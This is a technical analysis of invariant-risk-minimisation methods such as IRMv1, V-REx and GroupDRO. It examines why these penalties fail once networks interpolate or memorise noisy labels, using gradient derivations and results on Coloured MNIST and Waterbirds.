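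An error of one half is no better than tossing a coin. The third statement covers every learning method, including those that use the environment labels and any kind of penalty. A good interpolating classifier exists, since the one that uses only $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ fits the training set, but learning fails because no method can reliably pick it out from the many others that also fit.

#### Why interpolation brings in the spurious feature

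For a linear classifier with weights **w**, the error rate in environment θ is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\mathbf w\cdot\boldsymbol\mu_c + \theta\,\mathbf w\cdot\boldsymbol\mu_s}{\tau\,\|\mathbf w\|}\right)$$

where *Q*(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *t*. If **w** overlaps with $\boldsymbol\mu_s$ at least as much as with $\boldsymbol\mu_c$, the numerator is zero or negative at θ = −1, and the error is at least one half. The proof has to show that interpolation forces this overlap.

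The first step is to narrow the candidates for **w** to weighted sums of the training examples, $\sum_i \beta_i y_i \mathbf x_i$. The *N* training examples span only *N* of the *d* dimensions. Any part of **w** outside that span is a guess about the directions of $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_s$, and in very high dimensions such a guess is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to both, so it can be ignored.

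The next step of the proof concerns the weights β. The examples are nearly orthogonal, so each one's score depends mainly on its own weight. A classifier that fits them all with a margin must therefore give enough weight to the examples from each environment. But every example from the first environment contains some of the spurious direction. With θ₂ = 0, a classifier could cancel that direction only if its weights on the first environment summed to zero, and it then could not fit all of that environment's examples with a margin. For example, suppose the first environment has 800 examples and the second has 100, all with equal weight, and the spurious signal is twice as strong as the invariant one. The classifier then overlaps about 3.6 times as much with the spurious direction as with the invariant one (own arithmetic).

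The model has no label noise, and the harm comes from fitting correct labels through random details of single examples. The theorem applies to Qiao and Low's claim only if the penalty lets the network interpolate, and then it applies however close to zero the penalty is. A penalty that keeps the network from fitting its wrong labels also keeps it from interpolating, so the theorem does not apply.

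The theorem shows that bad settings exist, but it does not show that every dataset is one. It is strongest when the second environment is very small compared with the first, because it then holds for every θ₂, even if the two signals have similar strength. By the constants in the proof, however, this requires at least about 4,600 examples in the first environment for each one in the second, even at the largest margin (own arithmetic). For balanced environments or very small margins, the theorem holds only if θ₂ is close to zero and the invariant signal is much weaker than the spurious one.

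#### Why IRMv1 favours interpolation

With unlimited data, V-REx would work in this model. Wald and colleagues show that a classifier with the same distribution of losses in both environments must be perpendicular to $\boldsymbol\mu_s$ and therefore ignores the spurious feature. With finite data, the test fails because it uses losses on the same examples that the classifier has fitted.

An appendix to their paper shows that IRMv1 also favours interpolation with a large margin. Claim 1 covers linear models trained with a loss such as the logistic loss and a small additional penalty on the size of the weights, on any training set that some linear classifier fits perfectly. As the additional penalty shrinks to zero, the IRMv1 solution approaches the classifier with the largest margin. ERM ends up at the same classifier, as described earlier for gradient descent. Once a model fits every example,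 all the examples contribute to the IRMv1 gradient with the same sign. These contributions cannot cancel, so the gradient can approach zero only if the margins keep growing.

The equal-logit formula shows the same pattern for a fully fitted environment. At λ = 1,000, the penalty peaks at about 78 when the logit size is 1.28, then falls to 1.1 at 5 and 0.0002 at 10 (own arithmetic). Beyond the peak, increasing the logit size reduces both the loss and the penalty.

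Claim 1 describes the minimum of the objective, but because the IRMv1 penalty is not convex, the claim does not prove that gradient descent finds that minimum. In the simulations, however, IRMv1 without the additional penalty came very close to the largest-margin classifier, and so did V-REx.

#### The two-stage remedy and its tests

As a remedy, Wald and colleagues propose splitting each environment's data in half so that fitting and checking use different examples. They first learn a separate classifier for each environment from one half of its data, and allow these classifiers to interpolate. They then use the other half to find the best weighted sum of the two classifiers, requiring that examples of class +1 receive the same average score in both environments. With enough data, this requirement makes the spurious parts of the two classifiers cancel.

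The second stage fits only two numbers, so it cannot memorise the labels. It also uses examples that the first stage has not fitted, which can expose overconfidence that does not show on the training data. For example, the network that has memorised half of the wrong labels is 87.5% confident. If it classifies new digits by shape with the same confidence, its output agrees with only 75% of their noisy labels. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero on the training data but would be about 59 on the new digits at λ = 1,000 (own arithmetic).

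In simulations, Wald and colleagues used 800 examples with θ₁ = 1 and 100 with θ₂ = 0, and gradually increased the number of inputs. They trained linear models with ERM, IRMv1, V-REx, GroupDRO and two other methods, and repeated each setting with 15 random seeds. With few inputs, the invariance methods had a clearly lower robust error than ERM. Above about a hundred inputs, they began to fit the training data perfectly, and their advantage shrank as the number of inputs grew. In the largest models, IRMv1 was practically indistinguishable from ERM. Only the two-stage algorithm, which used V-REx in its second stage, did not fit the training data perfectly, and it continued to learn robust classifiers.

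They also tested the two-stage remedy on Waterbirds, the dataset of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. A fixed, pretrained network turned each image into 512 numbers, a random transformation converted these into between 50 and 2,500 features, and a logistic regression was trained on those features. The penalty discouraged differences between the two backgrounds in the false negative rate, which is the share of water birds that the model classifies as land birds. It was therefore a different penalty from IRMv1 and V-REx. In ordinary one-stage training, it reduced this gap as long as the model could not fit all its training images. With about 1,000 features or more, the model fit them all and the penalty stopped working. In two-stage training, the penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

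### A small penalty without memorisation

Unlimited data would prevent memorisation, but the penalty could still be misleadingly small. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume infinitely many examples from each training environment. In their model, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, but the means of the environmental features differ.

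They then construct a predictor that has almost no penalty but is not invariant. They draw a ball around the centre of each training environment in the space of environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's data. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and all features everywhere else, exactly as ERM would. The share of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. With 100 such features and one convenient choice of radius, this share is at most about four examples in a million (calculated here from their formula). The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of this share.

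A new environment whose centre lies far enough from all the training centres falls almost entirely outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM there. If the link between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor gets nearly all new examples wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the same construction works against V-REx.

"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" shows that, for linear models, the number of environments matters more than the amount of data. The best solution under the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features only if there are more training environments than environmental features, so two environments are enough for just one such feature. With too few environments, the best solution uses the environmental features and achieves a lower training loss than the invariant predictor.

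The ball construction shows that a predictor can satisfy the penalties on the training data and still follow a different rule elsewhere. It doesn't show that a predictor that has memorised its training data can satisfy them, because the construction involves no wrong labels or memorised images. The theorem also doesn't cover whether ordinary training would ever produce such an artificial predictor.

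### Repairs for large networks

Lin and colleagues propose a Bayesian version of IRM. Given the features the network extracts, they estimate a probability distribution over classifiers for each environment, instead of a single best classifier, and another distribution from all environments together. The penalty measures how much better an environment's own distribution explains its data than the shared one does. A single best classifier can depend heavily on a few examples, and averaging over many plausible classifiers reduces this dependence. According to the paper, the method consistently outperformed earlier versions of IRM on four datasets.

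The Bayesian penalty averages over a distribution of final classifiers, which makes overfitting in the last step less likely, but the distribution does not cover the network that extracts the features. If that network has memorised the labels and encodes them in its features, almost the same classifiers will suit every environment, and this penalty should be small as well.

*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) restricts the network's capacity. It proves for a linear model that once there are more features than training examples, a model that uses all the features reaches zero loss and zero penalty. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model without any invariant feature can do the same. More varied environments do not help, because the proof makes no assumption about how the environments differ.

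Their experiment on Coloured MNIST with 50,000 images is consistent with this. As they increased the width of the hidden layers from 64 to 640 units, test accuracy rose steadily under ERM. Under IRMv1, it fell once the width exceeded 160 units, even though training accuracy continued to rise.

Sparse IRM limits how many parameters the network can use and learns which ones to use during training. The limit applies from the start because a large network might otherwise discard the invariant features early, and later pruning could not bring them back. Zhou and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 29% over earlier methods. Limiting capacity also addresses label noise directly, since memorising hundreds of unrelated exceptions takes many parameters. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025) continues this line of work.

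Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) change the penalty in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. They first prove a more gradual version of the result by Lin and colleagues. If the total training loss is at most δ, the squared IRMv1 gradient in every training environment is at most 2*L*δ, where *L* limits how fast the gradient can change with the output scale. A low loss therefore makes the penalty small even if the loss isn't zero, and even if it comes from spurious features that happen to work in all the training environments.

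The new penalty squares the gradient of each example before averaging, so overconfidence on one example can no longer cancel underconfidence on another. A second term penalises the variance of this penalty across environments, following the idea behind V-REx. An alternative version penalises the worst weighted combination of the environments and allows negative weights, to imitate environments more extreme than those in the training data.

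The table gives their test accuracies in per cent with ResNet-18, a standard image network that is large for these tasks. Coloured FashionMNIST replaces the digits with items of clothing. PACS and VLCS contain real images from several sources.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Coloured FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
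| IRMv1 with the new penalty and variance term | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 56.7 |
| Bayesian IRM with the new penalty and variance term | 69.0 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 56.6 |

On Coloured MNIST, both repairs improved on IRMv1, and combining them worked best. Over the last 50 epochs, the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero, but the repaired versions had better test accuracy despite their higher penalties. On PACS and VLCS, the differences were mostly smaller than the variation between runs, and ERM had the highest accuracy on PACS.

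The new penalty does not remove the incentive to memorise noisy labels. In the equal-logit example with 25% noise, the average squared gradient is 0.23 for the shape rule. It rises to 0.44 when the network has memorised about two thirds of the wrong labels, then falls towards zero as memorisation nears completion (own arithmetic). Under IRMv1 the penalty stayed level along this path, so the initial rise is a new obstacle to memorisation. But the shape rule is now penalised for the wrong labels it rightly leaves unfitted, while a network that has memorised them all incurs almost no penalty.

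### Whether training gets there

Qiao and Low accept that complete memorisation is a valid local minimum of the penalised objective, since the loss is then zero, and therefore equal, in all environments, but they argue that training may not reach it. In an extended run of 20,000 steps on Coloured MNIST, their networks with strong IRMv1 and V-REx penalties did not severely memorise the noisy labels. Yoshida and Slavakis's results also suggest that a large network need not end up in the worst solution available. Their ResNet-18 could presumably have combined the colour rule with memorised exceptions, yet IRMv1 achieved more than twice the accuracy of ERM on Coloured MNIST.

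In the simulations of Wald and colleagues, by contrast, linear models did reach interpolation with the same two penalties. The existence of a memorising solution therefore does not determine what a given network will learn. Under IRMv1, a network can reach that solution either along a narrow path, on which accuracy and confidence rise together, or by crossing the peak in the penalty at moderate logits. Qiao and Low analyse the gradients on the second route to see whether the penalty can turn training back before it passes the peak. V-REx has no such peak when all environments have equal losses, so its resistance to memorisation has to come from differences between the environments during training.

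## How the penalties act on wrong labels during training

Ordinary training (ERM) always moves a logit towards the label in the training set. The gradient of one example's loss with respect to its logit φ is σ(φ) − *y*, so for an image labelled class 1, each step raises φ in proportion to 1 − σ(φ). If a 3 is wrongly labelled 1 and the network gives class 0 a probability of 75%, the pull towards the wrong label is 0.75. For a correctly labelled 8 that the network classifies with the same confidence, the pull is only 0.25. The fourth premise requires a penalty that cancels or reverses the pull on the 3.

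Qiao and Low write the gradient of each penalised objective as the ERM gradient times a coefficient. A coefficient above 1 speeds up the fitting of a label, and one between 0 and 1 slows it down. A negative coefficient reverses the step, so training increases the loss.

### IRMv1 with a single example

Their derivation for IRMv1 treats an environment as if it contained one example. The derivative of the loss with respect to the dummy scale *w*, taken at *w* = 1, is then *g* = φ(σ(φ) − *y*), and the penalty is λ*g*². Differentiating the penalty with respect to φ gives 2λ*g* times the derivative of *g*, which is σ(φ) − *y* + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)). Both the loss gradient and *g* contain the factor σ(φ) − *y*. Taking it out leaves the coefficient

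$$\alpha(\varphi) = 1 + 2\lambda\varphi\big[\sigma(\varphi) + \varphi\,\sigma(\varphi)(1-\sigma(\varphi)) - y\big]$$

The table gives its value for an image labelled 1 at λ = 100 (own calculation). The case *y* = 0 is symmetric.

| Logit φ | Coefficient α | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 437 | fitted much faster than under ERM |
| −1 | 187 | fitted much faster than under ERM |
| 0 | 1 | same as ERM |
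| 0.5 | −25 | pushed away |
| 1 | −13 | pushed away |
| 2 | 37 | fitted faster than under ERM |
| 5 | 28 | fitted faster than under ERM |

For *y* = 1 the bracket simplifies to −(1 − σ(φ))(1 − φσ(φ)), which changes sign where φσ(φ) = 1, at φ ≈ 1.28. The coefficient is negative between roughly 0 and 1.28, and this range forms a barrier. Its lower edge is at about 1/λ, consistent with Qiao and Low's remark that the threshold is inversely proportional to the penalty weight. When λ is below about 3.8, there is no barrier, only a range where training is slower (own arithmetic).

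The mislabelled 3 starts on the left of the table. The penalty does not protect it there, but drives the logit towards zero far faster than ERM would, because a confident contradiction of the label makes *g* large. The logit then stalls at about 0.01, where the network gives the wrong label a probability of 50.3%. The network has narrowly adopted the wrong label, but it cannot become confident in it without crossing the barrier at 1.28. Beyond that point the penalty falls as the logit grows, which is the one-example counterpart of Wald and colleagues' proof that IRMv1 favours large margins.

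The barrier stops training only if the steps are small. A large λ raises the barrier but also makes the steps larger, so the barrier is easier to jump over. For example, if each step changes the logit by 0.02 times the gradient, ERM moves from φ = −1 to −0.985, but IRMv1 at λ = 100 jumps past the barrier to 1.73 (own arithmetic). Such jumps may explain why the IRMv1 loss oscillates at high penalty weights.

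The formula for α is algebraically exact, but applying it to a whole network is a heuristic. α depends on the logit and the training label, not on whether that label is right, so a correctly labelled 8 would stall at 0.01 just like the mislabelled 3, and the network would learn nothing. Qiao and Low hypothesise that only patterns that work for most of the data can cross the hill. The formula cannot support this hypothesis because it has no term for other examples.

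### IRMv1 with a whole environment

In the actual IRMv1 objective, the gradients are averaged before they are squared. For an environment of *n* examples, let

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi_i\,(\sigma(\varphi_i) - y_i)$$

The penalty is λ*G*². Leaving out the common factor 1/*n*, the gradient for a single example becomes (own derivation)

$$(\sigma(\varphi) - y) + 2\lambda G\,\big[\sigma(\varphi) - y + \varphi\,\sigma(\varphi)(1-\sigma(\varphi))\big]$$

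With *n* = 1, this is Qiao and Low's result. For an image labelled 1, the gradient equals the ERM gradient times 1 + 2λ*G*(1 − φσ(φ)). The size and direction of the penalty's contribution now depend on *G*, a property of the whole environment. *G* is negative when the network is underconfident on the environment and positive when it is overconfident.

This example uses an environment of 1,000 digits, 250 of them mislabelled, and a network that classifies by shape. All logits have the same size, as in the earlier calculations, and λ = 100. The table shows the coefficient for wrong labels that the network has not memorised and for all labels that it fits (own calculations).

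| Wrong labels memorised | Confidence | *G* | Coefficient, unmemorised wrong labels | Coefficient, fitted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 75% | −0.011 | −1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 76% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 125 | 75% | −0.137 | −34 | −3.8 |
| 125 | 87.5% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 76% | +0.012 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

When memorisation runs ahead of confidence, as in the second and fourth rows, *G* is negative and training pushes the network away from fitting the unmemorised wrong labels. This is the resistance that the fourth premise requires, and it acts mostly on the intended images. In the fourth row, the unmemorised wrong labels also have the larger ERM gradient, so the net push away from them is about 26 times as strong as the push on the fitted ones. However, wrong labels that the network has already memorised get exactly the same gradient as correct labels.

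The resistance starts early, because at λ = 100 four memorised labels out of 250 are enough to turn the coefficient negative if confidence stays at 75%. The penalty barely opposes the first memorised label. That label lowers the environment's loss by about 0.0011 and adds only about 0.0001 to the penalty, because one image in a thousand hardly changes *G* (own arithmetic). A single image therefore no longer faces the high barrier of the one-example formula, and the penalty acts only on many memorised labels together.

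When confidence keeps pace, *G* returns to zero, every coefficient returns to 1, and training is ERM again. The penalty helps confidence catch up. Suppose the network can multiply all its logits by a common factor, for example by enlarging the weights in its last layer. In the second row of the table, the gradient with respect to that factor is 44 times as large as under ERM and points towards higher confidence (own derivation). After memorising ten labels, the network can therefore satisfy the penalty in two ways. It can hold back the other 240, which takes a separate adjustment for each image, or raise all logits a little, which takes only one. The second seems easier, and afterwards training pushes the network to fit the next few wrong labels as it would under ERM. In this simplified picture, IRMv1 slows memorisation but does not stop it, and training can move slowly along the zero-penalty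 path described earlier.

The last row of the table shows the opposite case, an overconfident network, for which *G* is positive. IRMv1 then pushes the network to fit each wrong label it has not memorised, almost four times as strongly as ERM does. This need not lead to memorisation, because lower confidence would also reduce the penalty.

#### When the environments disagree

So far, the two environments could have been identical. They differ if colour matches the true label for 90% of the digits in the first and 80% in the second. After 25% label noise is added, colour agrees with the training label for 70% of the digits in the first environment and 65% in the second. Under ERM, a network that relies on colour alone settles at 67.5% confidence, too low for the first environment and too high for the second. At λ = 100, the coefficient for labels that contradict the colour is −3.5 in the first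 environment and +5.5 in the second (own arithmetic).

This force persists when the network rescales its logits, so it keeps pushing the network to change its rule. But it may also encourage memorisation. Among 1,000 digits in the second environment, 350 have a label that contradicts their colour. Of these, 150 are correctly labelled digits in the unusual colour and 200 are mislabelled digits in the usual one. The penalty pulls all 350 towards their labels more strongly than ERM would. The network can respond by learning shape, which fits the 150 correctly labelled digits, or by memorising, which fits all 350. We can't tell from the gradients which is easier for a given network.

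#### The hill that a shared rule has to cross

Averaging also affects how easily a network learns a useful rule. A network that starts with all logits near zero is underconfident on every example. If it begins to classify by shape with 25% label noise, *G* is about −0.25 times the logit size, and at λ = 100 the penalty soon outweighs the gain. Training would stall at logits of about 0.02. As the logits grow further, the total loss rises from 0.69 to about 1.0 before it falls to 0.56 at the right level of confidence (own arithmetic). A rule that works for most of the data therefore faces a loss barrier because it moves most of the logits at once, while memorising a single label meets almost none. Qiao and Low's hypothesis suggests the reverse.

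In practice, a warm-up can take the network past this hill. The random hyperparameter search in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* used penalty annealing periods of 50 to 250 steps, in runs of 201 to 601 steps, before applying the full penalty weight, which ranged from 100 to a million. During the warm-up the network trains much as it would under ERM, so it can learn a general rule before the full penalty applies. It can also learn the colour rule, and if the warm-up lasts too long it can start to memorise wrong labels. The fourth premise thus depends on the training schedule as well as on λ, because the full penalty has to start after the network has learned the general rule but before it memorises the wrong labels.

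#### Small batches bring part of the barrier back

Networks don't compute *G* from the whole environment. Each step uses a small random batch from every environment, and the average over a batch fluctuates. With *b* images per environment, the expected penalty is (own derivation)

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat G^2\big] = \lambda G^2 + \frac{\lambda}{b}\operatorname{Var}(g)$$

where $\hat G$ is the batch average and Var(*g*) is the variance of the single-example gradients within the environment. The second term remains when *G* is zero. At that point it acts on each image exactly like Qiao and Low's one-example penalty, but with weight λ/*b* in place of λ. Yoshida and Slavakis penalise much the same quantity on purpose, whereas ordinary IRMv1 does so by accident.

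For *b* = 64 and λ = 100, the effective weight is 1.6, which is below the 3.8 needed for a barrier. The penalty term therefore slows the fitting of a label at moderate logits but does not reverse it. The barrier returns when λ is about 240 or higher (own arithmetic). Qiao and Low's formula therefore describes training with small batches and very large penalty weights better than it describes the objective as written.

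Under those conditions their hypothesis can hold if the noise is low. With 10% label noise, a network that classifies by shape should be 90% confident, which corresponds to a logit of 2.2. The correctly labelled images then lie beyond the barrier and the mislabelled ones in front of it, so the same formula pushes the two groups apart. With 25% noise, the appropriate logit is 1.1, and the correctly labelled images also fall within the range where a strong barrier pushes them back towards zero. The separation works less well as noise increases, which is when a network has the most to memorise (own arithmetic).

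### V-REx compares the losses

V-REx has no dummy scale, and its coefficient is the same for every example in an environment. In their analysis, Qiao and Low average the losses of the *m* environments instead of summing them, so with two environments a given λ has twice the effect that it has in the objective stated earlier. Raising one environment's loss $R_e$ also raises the mean $\bar R$, but this second effect cancels out because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. The derivative of the variance with respect to $R_e$ is therefore $\frac{2}{m}(R_e - \bar R)$, and the gradient of the whole objective is

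$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e}\big[1 + 2\lambda(R_e - \bar R)\big]\,\nabla R_e$$

This formula is exact for whole environments, unlike the one for IRMv1. If the losses are 0.50 and 0.52 and λ = 100, the mean is 0.51 and the coefficients are −1 and +3. Training then increases the first environment's loss as fast as ERM would reduce it. If that environment has the lower loss because the network has memorised more of its labels, the step undoes some of that memorisation, which Qiao and Low call "unlearning". When the losses are equal, both coefficients are 1 and the step is an ERM step.

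They hypothesise that this process removes features that lower the loss in only one environment and preserves those that are useful in all of them. Part of this follows from the formula, because the coefficients always add up to *m*, the number of environments. If a weight in the network represents digit shape and has the same gradient in both environments, V-REx changes it by −1 + 3 = 2 units and ERM changes it by 1 + 1 = 2, so the network learns the shared rule at its normal speed. A weight that singles out one mislabelled image in the first environment gets a coefficient of −1, so training weakens it.

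The hypothesis leaves out the environment that is behind. A weight that singles out a mislabelled image in that environment, here the second, gets a coefficient of +3, so V-REx makes the network memorise the image three times as fast as ERM would. V-REx adds as much memorisation in this environment as it removes in the one that is ahead, and the average coefficient stays at 1 (own observation). The network also relearns what it unlearned once the losses are equal. V-REx prevents the network from memorising one environment faster than the other, which limits total memorisation only if memorising both at the same pace is difficult.

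When colour is misleading, the same coefficients reduce the network's reliance on it, as they should. In the earlier comparison, the colour model's losses were 0.34 and 0.51, which gives coefficients of about −16 and +18 at λ = 100 (own arithmetic). V-REx therefore reverses the step that would raise the network's confidence in colour in the first environment, and enlarges the step that lowers it in the second. Memorised labels provide no such consistent signal, since each affects only its own environment.

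With 25% noise, batches of 64 images per environment and a network that classifies by shape, chance differences between two batches typically produce coefficients of about −7 and +9 even though the true losses are equal, so V-REx is rarely the same as ERM at any single step. Over many steps, these fluctuations act as a penalty on the spread of the losses within each environment. At λ = 100, this penalty multiplies the average pull on unmemorised wrong labels by 2.3 and the pull on correct labels by 0.6 (own derivation). On individual images, this favours fitting the wrong labels. The penalty also favours lower confidence throughout the network, which narrows the spread of the losses without memorisation.

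### Why the other methods have no such force

ERM gives every example's gradient a coefficient of 1 at every step, so the pull towards a wrong label weakens as the network fits it but never reverses. Any protection ERM offers against memorising wrong labels comes from other factors, such as early stopping or a network too small to memorise them.

Qiao and Low state, without a derivation, that memorising noisy data always lowers the training loss under both ERM and Mixup if the network has the capacity. This is too strong for Mixup. Suppose Mixup blends 60% of an image of a 3, wrongly labelled 1, with 40% of another image labelled 0. The blended label is 0.6, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.67 at a logit of 0.41 (own arithmetic). A very confident prediction in either direction increases the loss, so Mixup opposes overconfidence on blended images. However, it does not compare environments,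 and its gradient still pulls predictions on blends like this one towards a target that includes the wrong label.

GroupDRO compares the environments but never gives one a negative weight. In the training algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, the groups have non-negative weights that add up to 1, and each update increases the relative weight of groups with a high loss. The network then takes an ordinary gradient step, scaled by the group's weight. Krueger and colleagues allow negative weights in MM-REx, their minimax version of REx. It looks for the worst weighted sum of the losses, with weights that add up to 1 and can't fall below a chosen minimum. A minimum of zero gives GroupDRO. The table shows the weights when the two losses are 0.50 and 0.52 (own arithmetic).

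| Method | Environment with loss 0.50 | Environment with loss 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 |
| GroupDRO, exact maximum | 0 | 1 |
| MM-REx, minimum weight −1 | −1 | 2 |
| V-REx, λ = 100 | −1 | 3 |

The exact version of GroupDRO stops training on the environment with the lower loss, which can pause memorisation there but cannot reverse it. Meanwhile the network keeps fitting the other environment, including its wrong labels, until that environment has the lower loss and training switches back. The network can therefore memorise both environments in turn, and once every training loss is zero, GroupDRO has no loss left to reduce.

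The practical algorithm shifts the weights more gradually. If two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.50 and 0.52, and the step size for the weights is 0.01, the weights only reach 0.45 and 0.55 after 1,000 updates per group (own arithmetic). With losses this close, GroupDRO trains almost like ERM. Qiao and Low expect GroupDRO to slow memorisation for a while because it prioritises the worst group, but not to prevent it.

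Results without added label noise are consistent with this view, at least on CelebA. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence with standard regularisation, ERM and GroupDRO both reached a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. With early stopping, which ends training before the network can fit every label, GroupDRO reached 88.3% and ERM 25.0%. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO was ahead even at convergence, with 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM, so fitting the training set does not always erase its advantage. Early stopping still raised GroupDRO's accuracy there by nine percentage points.

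MM-REx and V-REx behave differently when the losses are nearly equal. With two environments, MM-REx penalises the absolute difference between the losses, so its weights stay at −1 and 2 however small the gap becomes, and they swap abruptly when the other environment has the larger loss. The V-REx coefficients approach 1 smoothly as the gap closes. Krueger and colleagues prefer V-REx partly because they expect this smoothness to make training more stable, but it also means that the resistance to wrong labels fades as the losses become equal. At λ = 100, V-REx reverses a step only if the losses differ by more than 0.01. In an environment of 1,000 digits, a network that is 75% confident creates a gap of that size by memorising ten more labels there than in the other environment (own arithmetic).

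## Tests on Coloured MNIST with small networks

Qiao and Low tested on Coloured MNIST whether invariance penalties leave a trained network with fewer memorised labels and better predictions, which the gradient formulas cannot show. IRMv1 and V-REx clearly beat ordinary training. The result is hard to interpret, because noisy labels can make a network rely on colour even if it memorises nothing.

### The original result

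The original Coloured MNIST already had 25% label noise. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on it ten times with each method. The table gives the average percentage accuracy against the noisy labels.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

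ERM failed here with very little memorisation. Colour predicts 85% of the training labels and shape 75%, and no combination of the two can exceed 85% (own arithmetic). ERM reached 87.4% training accuracy, so it used other details to fit a few labels, but a network that had memorised all the labels would have reached 100%. ERM relied on colour because colour was the better predictor. On grey images with the same label noise, training and test accuracy were almost equal, which suggests that the network memorised few labels there too.

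### The experiment with varying noise

Qiao and Low varied the noise rate from 0 to 25% and trained a small convolutional network for 5,000 steps. They used DomainBed, a standard framework for comparing domain generalisation methods, to train each method with 20 random hyperparameter settings, and repeated this search three times. Each time they chose the network with the highest accuracy on a small validation set from the test distribution. They compared only networks from the last training step, so no method could benefit from early stopping.

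The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard error over the three searches. The last column gives the noise memorisation score, which is the share of mislabelled training images for which the network outputs the wrong label it was given.

| Method | No noise | 5% noise | 10% noise | 15% noise | 25% noise | Memorisation score at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 ± 0.1 | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 77.8 ± 1.9 | 63.1 ± 0.8 | 39.5 ± 1.2 | 74.5 |
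| Mixup | 97.3 ± 0.2 | 90.8 ± 1.1 | 82.3 ± 0.9 | 66.4 ± 2.9 | 24.7 ± 1.9 | 77.7 |
| GroupDRO | 97.3 ± 0.1 | 91.1 ± 0.7 | 84.5 ± 1.7 | 74.9 ± 1.7 | 48.3 ± 1.0 | 54.5 |
| V-REx | 96.7 ± 0.1 | 90.9 ± 0.8 | 84.1 ± 1.8 | 82.3 ± 3.1 | 57.8 ± 2.0 | 41.2 |
| IRMv1 | 96.8 ± 0.3 | 89.5 ± 1.1 | 86.5 ± 3.8 | 76.6 ± 7.0 | 73.2 ± 9.1 | 26.8 |

Without noise, every method learned to use shape, even though colour predicted the label correctly for 85% of the training images. With 25% noise, IRMv1 was almost 34 percentage points ahead of ERM, and V-REx was 18 points ahead. Methods with higher memorisation scores generally had lower accuracy. Qiao and Low see this relationship as support for their account.

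The 75% ceiling in the original experiment does not apply to IRMv1's 73.2%, because Qiao and Low added noise only to the training environments. The spread of their results also fits clean test labels. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong, a network that relied on shape could not exceed about 75%, and three results averaging 73.2% could have a standard error of at most 1.8, far below the reported 9.1 (own arithmetic). With clean labels, a network that relies on shape should reach about 97%, as it did without noise.

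The two experiments can be compared more fairly on test images where shape and colour indicate different classes. If we assume that a network always predicts the true class when shape and colour agree, ERM followed colour in about 89% of the conflicts in the original experiment, and IRMv1 in about 12%. In the newer experiment, ERM followed colour in 67% and IRMv1 in 30% (own arithmetic). IRMv1 still helped, but by this measure it suppressed colour less well than in 2019.

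Qiao and Low trained for 20,000 steps at 25% noise. Strong IRMv1 and V-REx penalties limited memorisation in this run, but ERM, Mixup and GroupDRO went on to memorise the noisy labels. GroupDRO's advantage over ERM in the shorter run therefore depended partly on when training stopped, as it did in Sagawa and colleagues' tests on CelebA.

### Which label the colour follows

Qiao and Low's theory assumes that colour follows the true label, but in the original dataset and in later work such as *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), it follows the noisy label. This choice determines which feature better predicts the training labels. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the noisy training label, averaged over the two environments (own arithmetic).

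| Label noise | Shape | Colour, if it follows the true label | Colour, if it follows the noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 5% | 95% | 81.5% | 85% |
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 85% |
| 15% | 85% | 74.5% | 85% |
| 25% | 75% | 67.5% | 85% |

If colour follows the true label, shape remains the better predictor of the noisy label at every noise rate below 50%, and colour adds no information beyond what shape provides. ERM would then learn shape with unlimited data, so its failure would have to come from the limited training set, as the memorisation argument requires.

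If colour follows the noisy label, colour becomes the better predictor above 15% noise. At 25%, ERM would rely on colour even with unlimited data and no memorisation. IRMv1 and V-REx would do better simply because colour's reliability differs between the environments. Both methods were designed for this effect, so the result at 25% noise would largely repeat the 2019 experiment.

It is unclear from the paper whether Qiao and Low added the label noise before or after they assigned the colours. In the proofs, they count mislabelled images as if colour followed the true label. When describing the experiment, they write that colour alone achieves 85% training accuracy. With 25% noise, this is true only if colour follows the noisy label, but the sentence may describe the data before they added noise. In an appendix, they write that the dataset has 25% noise by default, which is how Arjovsky and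 colleagues built it. The code that Qiao and Low released, NoiseRobustDG, should show the order.

### What the memorisation score counts

The published results offer a clue to whether colour follows the noisy label or the true one, because the memorisation score has a flaw. In a two-class task, any error on a mislabelled image matches its training label. If a network classifies a 3 as a high digit because it is green, and the 3 carries the wrong label 1, the score counts this as memorisation. A network that used only colour and memorised nothing would score 85% if colour follows the noisy label and 15% if it follows the true one (own arithmetic).

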